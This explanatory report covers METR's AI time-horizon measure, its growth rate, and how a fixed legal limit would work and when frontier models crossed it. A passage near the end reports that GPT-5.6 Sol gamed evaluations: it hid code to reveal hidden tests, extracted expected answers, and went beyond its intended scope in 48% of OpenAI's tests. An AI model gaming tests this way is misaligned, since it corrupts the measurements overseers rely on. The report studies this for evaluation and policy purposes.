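# When AI systems would cross fixed legal time-horizon limits under fast and slow growth

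## What is an AI time horizon, and how would a law use one as a limit?

An AI time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system is predicted to complete with a given probability. For example, a system with a 50% time horizon of two hours has a predicted one-in-two chance of completing a task that takes such a person two hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and publishes the main series of results. A law could restrict systems once their time horizon reaches a fixed limit, such as one hour, a workday of 8 hours or a workweek of 40 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the strongest models had reached about a workweek on METR's tasks by autumn 2026, so AI systems may already have crossed some of these limits, depending on how the law is worded.

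### How METR measures a time horizon

Measuring a time horizon starts with timing people on tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks and timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on most of them. The professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The time for each task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no successful human times to use and estimated the figure instead.

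The tasks take people anywhere from seconds to many hours. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes about 3 seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a trading simulator by writing custom code for graphics chips takes 8 hours. Kwa and colleagues put the shortest tasks that could stand alone as paid projects at around one hour, and they regard eight-hour tasks as valuable software projects. The one-hour and one-workday marks therefore have some practical meaning as well as being round numbers.

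Next, the AI system attempts the same tasks. METR connects a language model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it. METR then runs the system several times on each task (about eight times in the original study) and counts each run as a pass or a fail. If a task has a sliding score, METR bases the pass mark on human performance. METR staff also look for reward hacks, which are runs that earn the score without doing the work.

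The last step is a curve. For each system METR fits a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. Because of the logarithm, the step from one hour to two counts the same as the step from ten hours to twenty. One can write the curve as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are two numbers estimated from the system's results. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the time horizon at any success rate p, a formula that METR set out in a March 2026 note on its modelling:

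time horizon at success rate p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of about 0.58, the term in brackets at 80% is 1/0.8 − 1, or 1/4. The exponent is 1/0.58, or about 1.72, and 1/4 raised to that power is about 0.092. Multiplying this by 12 hours gives an 80% horizon of about 1.1 hours. The same curve gives the system a 90% horizon of 16 minutes, a 56% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a forty-hour one.

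Twelve hours is a realistic figure because it is METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026. The gap between the two horizons depends on β. With a β of 1, the 80% horizon would be 3 hours instead of 1.1. The 80% horizon in the worked example is about 11 times shorter than the 50% horizon, while Kwa and colleagues found that it was 4 to 6 times shorter for the models they tested.

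An AI system's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

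The curve also assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) relaxed that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs close to linearly. Legal limits of 30 minutes and 5 hours are therefore much further apart in difficulty than limits of 3 and 30 minutes, though both pairs differ by a factor of ten.

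### What the number leaves out

The hours in an AI time horizon are the time a person took to do the task, not the time an AI system can run unattended, as people often assume. METR describes the horizon as a measure of a task's difficulty. AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools) are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and often write code in one go. A system with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task well within a morning. A system could also run for a week on easy, repetitive work and still have a short horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

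The tasks are also a narrow sample of work. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and in versions of the suite before November 2026 they were self-contained, with success criteria that a computer could check. The people who provided the human completion times had no prior context for the tasks, like a new hire or a freelance contractor. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on METR's own code changes, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. At that ratio, a task that takes an outsider eight hours would take an insider between about half an hour and an hour and a half.

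In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with longer and more open-ended tasks. Some of the new tasks call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. On everyday work the results are weaker too: when the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models its own staff's tasks, none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) writes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

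### Why a numerical test of autonomy appeals

Some people want AI development to stop at tools, which carry out a step that a person has chosen, or at narrow systems, which do one kind of job. They worry about a general system that can pursue a goal through a long chain of steps with nobody checking along the way. Kwa and colleagues mention that sufficiently capable systems could develop weapons autonomously or replicate themselves outside human control. In September 2026, US lawmakers unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

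Any such rule needs a limit that an inspector can check. The word "tool" does not provide one, because the same language model can answer a single question in a chat window or work through a whole software project, depending on the software around it. A number at least gives developers and regulators a shared measure when they disagree.

Numerical thresholds in AI law are currently usually based on training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs poses systemic risk, which brings extra obligations. *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, a 2025 position paper, cites a proposal by Cohen and colleagues to use training compute as a basis for prohibiting the development of certain agents.

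A legal limit based on compute has known weaknesses. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that let a developer produce a frontier model while staying under the threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and using far more compute when the model runs. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated, because the compute behind frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

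A time horizon avoids the first problem because it depends on what the finished system can do, however the developer built it. It is also measured in a unit that legislators understand without special training. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a common currency for very different kinds of task. A time-horizon limit would still age, though, because a fixed number of hours stays the same, just as a fixed number of FLOPs does.

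One of two serious objections to using a time horizon as a legal trigger concerns timing and coverage. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours compute because it is objective and lets regulators step in early, and rejects capability evaluations as the main trigger because no evaluation can account for every risk. Somebody has to build and test a system before its time horizon is known, so a ban on developing systems past a given horizon would take effect only after the development was over.

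The other objection is that capability and autonomy are different. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision that developers make separately from the system's capability. A model with a twelve-hour horizon has little autonomy inside a product that asks for approval before each step, while a much weaker model with free use of somebody's bank account has a lot. On this view, a time-horizon limit would catch the first and miss the second, which is awkward for anyone who wants to keep AI as a tool. The limit looks better to those who think a capable model will sooner or later run without the approval step, whatever its first developer intended.

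### Who has proposed it, and whether any law contains it

No enacted law or introduced bill is known to contain a time-horizon figure. One may still exist, since members of Congress alone had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development* (Bullis, 2026). The bills and laws whose triggers are known use other measures. For example, the FRONTIER Act, which two Republican members of the House of Representatives announced in July 2026, scales its duties to the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

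Nor has a worked-out proposal for a time-horizon limit turned up in the policy literature. The nearest approaches are these:

- The Center for AI Policy's *The Rapid Rise of Autonomous AI* (2025), published in the month the measure appeared, recommended it to policymakers as a way to quantify autonomy. That is a case for watching the number, which is some way short of writing it into a statute.
- *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) wants rules that depend on how far an agent operates autonomously, judged by its sequences of actions. An action sequence records what the agent does, so it can come apart from the time horizon: a stronger system may need fewer actions for the same task.
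- *An Autonomy-Based Classification* proposes a scale of autonomy levels for deciding who is liable when an agent causes harm, with the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as the model. It has levels and no hours.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to capabilities, has a threshold for AI speeding up AI research, but that threshold is based on the pace of progress rather than a time horizon. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the test is whether overall progress runs twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

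### What a statute would have to specify

A statute might forbid the release of any AI system "with a time horizon of eight hours or more". No one could apply this limit until the law also specified the success rate, the task suite, who measures the time horizon, which models it covers, and what happens when a model crosses the limit.

The choice of success rate can determine whether a system exceeds the limit. The system in the worked example has a 12-hour horizon at 50%, which is over an eight-hour limit, but at 80% its horizon is one-seventh of that limit. The choice should depend on the harm the legislature wants to prevent. A 50% rate is arguably too lenient if a system would be dangerous even when it succeeds only occasionally, because someone can run it again after a failure. For work that people will hand over and not check, 80% is arguably too low. However, higher rates are not available.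 METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A law that names a task suite must also name the version. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated 14 models, whose horizons changed somewhat (METR, 2026). A limit defined simply as "METR's time horizon" would therefore change in meaning whenever METR changed its tasks. But if the law fixed the version at Time Horizon 1.1, nobody could test a one-workweek limit, because METR labels measurements above 16 hours on that version unreliable. The suite also determines the kind of work measured, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

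Someone would also have to measure the time horizons. METR is a private body with limited capacity, and it tells readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026, the recent models for which it had no horizon estimate included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A law could assign the measurements to a public agency or to developers, but it would still have to specify which scaffold and how much computing the tester may use, because a badly equipped system scores lower than it could. It would also have to say how to handle uncertainty. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. With an eight-hour limit, the model would be over the limit on the central estimate but under it at the low end of the interval.

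A law that relied on METR's published series would not cover models that a company uses only in-house, because the series consists of public models. METR also tests each model together with a scaffold, and someone else may later build a better one for the same model. The law would have to say whether the model then crosses the limit, and whether its developer or the scaffold's builder is responsible.

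The legal consequences of crossing a limit range from the EU's presumption of systemic risk, which brings added duties, to the outright ban in the superintelligence bill. A measurement error does far more harm if it forces a product off the market than if it leads to an extra audit. The statute must also say what happens to models already on sale when it takes effect, and who may change the number. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that the European Commission can update the AI Act's compute threshold without full approval from Parliament. A time-horizon limit is strictly fixed if only an amendment can change it, and how long AI systems stay below it depends on how fast their horizons grow.

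## How fast has the time horizon been growing?

The frontier time horizon, the longest measured for any model released by a given date, doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. Since 2024 it has doubled faster, about every 4 months, and METR's November 2026 estimate is 3.6 months. In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3 with a 7-month doubling time and 8 with a 4-month one. Going from a one-hour horizon to a 40-hour workweek takes 5.3 doublings, which is 37 months on the slow trend and 21 months on the fast one.

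### How METR calculates a doubling time

METR plots the 50% horizon of each frontier model against the date on which its developer announced it. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so every doubling takes up the same height and steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Kwa and colleagues fitted that line by ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points. One can write it as

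log₂(horizon) = a + b × (release date)

where a sets the height of the line and b sets its slope. With dates in days, b is the number of doublings per day, and 1/b is the doubling time.

The time horizon rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for its o3 model in 2025. That 3,300-fold increase is just under 12 doublings in a little over six years, or about one every six months. The fitted line gives a slightly longer doubling time of 207 days (6.8 months), partly because o3 lies well above it. Kwa and colleagues put the probability of such a large deviation at 0.6% if the long-run trend still held, and they took the deviation as a sign that growth might have sped up.

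To see how much the result depended on their choice of tasks, they refitted the line 10,000 times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs. The doubling time was between 166 and 240 days in 95% of cases. The horizons of individual models are much less certain, but if a suite happens to contain easy tasks, every model's horizon rises together. This moves the line up without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same.

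A later reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), supports this. It allowed for errors in the human completion times, including the attempts in which people failed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the human times for those tasks would then be too short. This bias remains untested.

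The choice of start year makes a much bigger difference. A straight-line fit that begins in 2019 averages the slower early years with the faster recent ones. METR's series has only three models from before 2023 (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5), but they strongly affect the slope because they are far in time from the others. Moving the start by even a few months can matter. On Time Horizon 1.1, the horizon is 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version, and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Between the first and last of these models, the horizon doubled every 151 days. Starting from the November 2023 version leaves out eight months with almost no growth and shortens the doubling time to 116 days.

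A later start year describes the current pace better but leaves fewer models to fit. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 onwards and said they had low confidence in the trend for that period.

### The estimates from 2025 and 2026

For the 2024 models alone, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days, or 4.7 months. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days over the whole period, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source software projects, the doubling time was only about 70 days. Kwa and colleagues suspected that this was too short because the benchmark's time estimates for its easiest tasks were too low, which would make weak early models look worse than they were and growth look faster.

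In August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By that measure, progress in 2025 was around 50% faster than the historical rate. The 2024 figure is six weeks longer than the one from Kwa and colleagues, which indicates how unreliable an estimate from a single year is.

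Five months later METR recalculated the trend on Time Horizon 1.1. The overall doubling time was 196.5 days, compared with 195.8 on the old suite. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR reused the old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 130.8 days on the new suite, down from 165.3 on the old one.

The latest estimate, from Kinniment and colleagues' update of 20 November 2026, is a doubling time of 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. That interval corresponds to growth of about 5-fold to 50-fold per year.

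| Estimate | Task suite | Models covered | Doubling time in days | Doubling time in months | 95% interval in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 1.0 | 2019–2025 | 207 | 6.8 | 5.5–7.9 |
| | 1.0 | 2024 | 143 | 4.7 | – |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 1.0 | historical | 210 | 6.9 | – |
| | 1.0 | 2024 | 185 | 6.1 | – |
| | 1.0 | 2025 | 135 | 4.4 | – |
| METR, January 2026 | 1.0 | since 2019 | 195.8 | 6.4 | 5.3–7.3 |
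| | 1.0 | since 2023 | 165.3 | 5.4 | 4.2–6.9 |
| | 1.0 | since 2024 | 108.9 | 3.6 | – |
| | 1.1 | since 2019 | 196.5 | 6.5 | – |
| | 1.1 | since 2023 | 130.8 | 4.3 | 3.5–5.3 |
| | 1.1 | since 2024 | 88.6 | 2.9 | – |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 2 | frontier | 110 | 3.6 | 2.1–4.9 |

The evidence for faster growth became firmer over this period. On the old suite, the interval for models since 2023 included the long-run figure of about 6.4 months, so the apparent speed-up could have been due to chance. The upper bound of the interval fell to 5.3 months on Time Horizon 1.1 and to 4.9 in the November update. A 7-month doubling time therefore describes growth in 2026 poorly, although it fits the period from 2019 as a whole. The 4-month figure is close to the middle of the recent estimates and a little slower than the latest one.

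Doubling times of four months and seven months are both in use. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a range of four to seven months as an input to a model of how AI might speed up AI research. Press coverage has sometimes confused the two figures. Newsroom America and Faisal both wrote that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but its headline figure was seven.

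### What the November 2026 update added

By 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. The longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people about 30 hours, and by autumn the strongest models had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. METR had warned in January that the suite contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. When a model succeeds on nearly everything, METR has to estimate its 50% horizon by extending the fitted curve beyond the data.

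The new suite addresses this problem with much longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues also had the models score philosophical arguments, as one test of the judgment needed to automate AI research, and the models did worse than people.

The 3.6-month figure depends partly on how much harder the longer tasks are than the shorter ones, a problem Nguyen and Fithian raised a month before the update. The near-linear pattern they found covers tasks of up to 30 hours, and longer tasks need not follow it. If difficulty rises more slowly beyond 30 hours, a model could double its horizon with a smaller improvement in ability than before, while a faster rise would make progress look slower than it is.

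### Did the tasks make growth look faster?

Several things may explain the faster pace since 2024, and more than one may be right. One is that METR changed its set of tasks between versions 1.0 and 1.1, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. The estimates for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 then fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the measured growth faster. METR thinks that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and that its move to new testing software had only a small effect.

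This cannot explain the whole speed-up, because growth also sped up within the old suite. With the same tasks throughout, the doubling time there was 195.8 days for the full period and 108.9 days for models since 2024.

The choice of tasks could also affect measured growth because a model can cross the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes with a modest gain in ability. Frontier models crossed it between late 2023 and early 2025, when growth seemed to pick up. But growth stayed fast afterwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. Both horizons are above the flat stretch, and the increase is equivalent to a doubling every 3.7 months. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential. When they estimated each system's ability directly,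 without converting it into human time, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's horizons.

Some critics accept that the models improved on METR's tasks but doubt that they improved as fast elsewhere. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most tasks in the range that then decided the estimates were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning jobs, which AI companies deliberately train for. The range had only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Newsroom America's report on the November update similarly says that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and maths because a computer can check the answers, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

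*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, into METR-style horizons. At 80% success, these horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than expected from METR's trend. The gap in horizon length is hard to dismiss, but four months is only about one doubling on the fast trend, too short a period to establish a different growth rate.

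The Epoch index, which covers many more kinds of problem than METR's tasks, began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026. METR's choice of tasks is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the speed-up in its time horizons.

### Was it a one-off gain from reinforcement learning?

The same essay argues that the fast pace is real but temporary. When AI companies began training models heavily with reinforcement learning, it used only a small share of their computing power, so they could scale it up very quickly at little extra cost. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as total computing power, and the author expects the doubling time to return to 7 months in 2026 or 2027.

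A temporary speed-up would permanently lengthen the time horizon. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months multiplies the horizon by about 116, while two years of doubling every 7 months multiplies it by about 11. The faster rate leaves the horizon roughly ten times longer, equivalent to about two extra years of growth at the old rate. A legislature that waited for growth to return to normal would still have about two years less before systems crossed a fixed limit.

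The 80% horizon provides some support for this view. One commenter on the essay observed that the 80% horizon stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier slope after o3. The 50% horizon showed no such slowdown. Another commenter suspected that measurement noise had inflated the latest 50% estimates and noted that some METR staff thought so too. If the two horizons really have separated, a legal limit set at 80% success would become outdated more slowly than one set at 50%. But the argument relied on a handful of models at the time.

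Greenblatt's account of 2025 fits less well with a large one-off gain. He had thought it plausible that much more reinforcement learning would raise the time horizon to 8 hours by August 2025. Companies did scale up reinforcement learning, and some also did training runs much larger than GPT-4's, but progress was fairly steady and somewhat faster than before, with no very large jump.

### Has the pace changed for good?

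The 2026 results are the best evidence so far that the speedup is lasting. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated that the long-run trend of doubling every 7 months would put the frontier a little below 20 hours by the end of the year. Her own forecast was 24 hours, to allow for a faster recent trend, and she gave a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by autumn the frontier was at about a workweek. METR measured the later figure on a different suite, so the comparison is approximate, but the horizon was already about twice what the 7-month trend predicted for the end of the year. Doubling every 4 months from Opus 4.5 would give about 50 hours by the end of December.

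AI systems now do part of the research that improves them, which could cause lasting growth. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with unusual access to the company. Its main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence about the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

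The baseline for that comparison, March 2024 to October 2025, is part of the fast period. If the time horizon's growth had sped up by the same factor, its doubling time would have fallen from about 4 months to about 2. The November estimate of 3.6 months does not show such a drop, but its interval reaches down to 2.1 months, and a line fitted to several years of models would pick up only part of a recent change.

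Other readings of the Anthropic data give a smaller lasting change. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had rejected the idea that a jump alone could explain the results. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, and did not require more research effort. If so, a temporary gain overlapped with a lasting one, and the doubling time could lengthen again without returning fully to 7 months.

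## When were the one-hour, one-workday and one-workweek marks passed?

At 50% success on METR's tasks, frontier AI systems reached a time horizon of one hour in early 2025, one workday in February 2026 and about one workweek by September 2026. A legislator drafting a limit in early 2025 could have estimated the workday and workweek dates from a starting horizon and a doubling time. The accuracy of those estimates would have depended mostly on the doubling time chosen.

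### From a doubling time to a date

Suppose the frontier horizon is H₀ on date t₀ and doubles every D months. By a later date t it has gone through (t − t₀)/D doublings, so it has grown to

H(t) = H₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/D)

To find when it reaches a limit L, set H(t) equal to L, divide both sides by H₀ and take the base-2 logarithm. The result is log₂(L/H₀) = (t − t₀)/D, and solving for t gives the crossing date:

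t = t₀ + D × log₂(L/H₀)

Here t₀ is the release date of the model that holds the record when the calculation is made, and H₀ is that model's horizon. The logarithm is the number of doublings that remain. Going from one hour to an eight-hour workday takes 3 doublings, and going from one hour to a 40-hour workweek takes 5.3. Multiplying by D converts doublings to months.

An error in the starting horizon shifts every crossing date by the same amount. If the true horizon is twice the measured one, the frontier will reach each limit one doubling time sooner. An error in the doubling time, D, matters more for distant limits, because the formula multiplies D by the number of doublings. Using 7 months instead of 4 adds 9 months to the time needed to reach the one-workday limit and 16 months for the one-workweek limit.

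The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. That is doubtful below half an hour, given the flat stretch in difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found, but more reasonable between an hour and a workweek. The formula also assumes smooth growth, but the frontier advances in jumps, when companies release better models.

### A projection from early 2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about one hour. Starting from that model, the fast trend crosses the workday mark in late February 2026 (3 doublings × 4 months = 12 months) and the workweek mark in early December 2026 (5.3 doublings × 4 months ≈ 21 months). The slow trend crosses the workday mark in late November 2026 and the workweek mark around the start of April 2028.

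A careful reader in March 2025 would probably have chosen the slow trend, because it was METR's headline figure and was based on six years of models, while the faster estimate came from 2024 alone. The slow trend would have given a legislator 21 months before a workday limit began to apply and more than three years before a workweek limit did.

### What the record shows

The table lists models that set or extended the record, with their 50% horizons. METR measured the four 2025 models on each of its first two task suites. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from the newer suite METR introduced in November 2026.

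| Model | Release date | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Time Horizon 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 1 h | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 h | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | at least 16 h | – |
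| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | – | about a workweek |

The figures available at the time differed slightly from METR's later recalculation on the same suite. On GPT-5's release, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed its time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous record holder, xAI's Grok 4, and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3.

AI systems reached the one-hour mark in February or April 2025, depending on the task suite. On Time Horizon 1.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached exactly 60 minutes in February. On the original suite it was four minutes short, and o3 became the first model past an hour in April. METR published the measure around the same time, so a one-hour limit based on its paper would have been out of date almost immediately.

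Claude Opus 4.6 passed the eight-hour workday mark in February 2026, with a time horizon of 12 hours. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, so a regulator watching the record-holding models would have had little warning.

The 40-hour workweek mark is harder to date. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its dashboard, along with a warning about measurements above 16 hours. It gave the model's time horizon as "at least 16 hours", so the true figure could have been much closer to 40.

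The next strong candidate was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in June. METR (2026) began testing it on Time Horizon 1.1 before release and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon is longer if such runs count as successes than if they count as failures. A law with a workweek limit would have needed a rule for counting these runs to determine whether Sol exceeded the limit.

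OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the next flagship model, describes a similar contrast. When OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their intended scope on difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test is OpenAI's own and covers one kind of misbehaviour, but the result suggests that a time horizon for Astra depends less than one for Sol on how the tester handles cheating.

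OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Faisal, citing an article in The Information, reports that METR's November update put recent models, including Astra, at about a working week. September is therefore the latest date for the workweek mark among public models, and the true date could be some months earlier. As a rough check, if Mythos had a horizon of 16 hours in April, doubling every 4 months would bring the frontier to 40 hours in mid-September.

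Companies may have passed each mark earlier with unreleased models. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. In four interviews, researchers described progress towards automated AI research as moving from software tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more. Public models made the same increase in task length on METR's tasks within about a year, but software tasks with checkable answers are easier than research projects of the same length.

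The date also depends on the kind of task. In March 2026 Cotra cited AI agents that had written a C compiler and ported a large game, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. She thought agents already seemed to have a horizon of more than a hundred hours on software tasks with extremely precise specifications. By that estimate, agents had passed the one-workweek mark on such tasks alone at least six months before September.

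### Which trend came closer

The fast trend predicted the workday and workweek crossings much more accurately than the slow trend. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the fast trend's date for the workday was about three weeks too late, and the slow trend's was more than nine months too late. For the workweek, the fast trend was three months late and the slow trend nearly 19 months late. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra, the frontier time horizon doubled 5.3 times in 18.3 months, or once every 3.4 months.

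The change of suite between those two models makes the last figure uncertain. When METR moved from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, equal to about two and a half months of growth on the fast trend. A similar shift could account for most of the three months by which Astra beat the fast projection. It could not account for the gap between Astra and the slow trend, which implied a frontier of about 6 hours in September 2026. For the slow trend to be right, METR would have to have overstated the horizon more than sixfold. Faisal notes that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, so an error is quite possible, but a sixfold error would be far larger than any correction METR has made to a model so far.

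The result is different for the one-hour mark, where the slow trend came closer. METR's measure did not exist when GPT-4 was released in March 2023, but the formula can be run from that date. On Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, which is 4.1 doublings short of an hour. The fast trend gives July 2024 and the slow trend August 2025, so the actual date of February 2025 is slightly nearer to the slow one. On the original suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes, and the slow trend gives March 2025, less than a month before o3 passed the mark. The slow trend's 7-month doubling time therefore worked well for the first mark, but it stopped working soon afterward.

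Repeating the projection with newer models would have exposed the problem. The next table applies the formula from each of four record-holding models, using the horizon METR had published for that model by the time of the next record-holder.

| Starting model | Horizon used | Workday, fast trend | Workday, slow trend | Workweek, fast trend | Workweek, slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | February 2026 | November 2026 | December 2026 | April 2028 |
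| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | March 2026 | August 2026 | December 2026 | January 2028 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | February 2026 | March 2026 | November 2026 | August 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | passed | passed | September 2026 | February 2027 |

If a doubling time is right, the projected date should stay roughly the same as new models arrive. On the slow trend, the projected workweek date moved 14 months earlier over one year, with every recalculation moving it earlier. On the fast trend, it moved by three months. A legislature that adopted a limit in spring 2025 based on the slow projection could have seen by the end of that year that the date was moving earlier, although by then the workday mark was only two or three months away.

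### How dated forecasts turned out

On 14 January, Cotra published a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. She later revised the forecast publicly. The frontier time horizon reached the 80th percentile of her original forecast almost four months before the end of the year.

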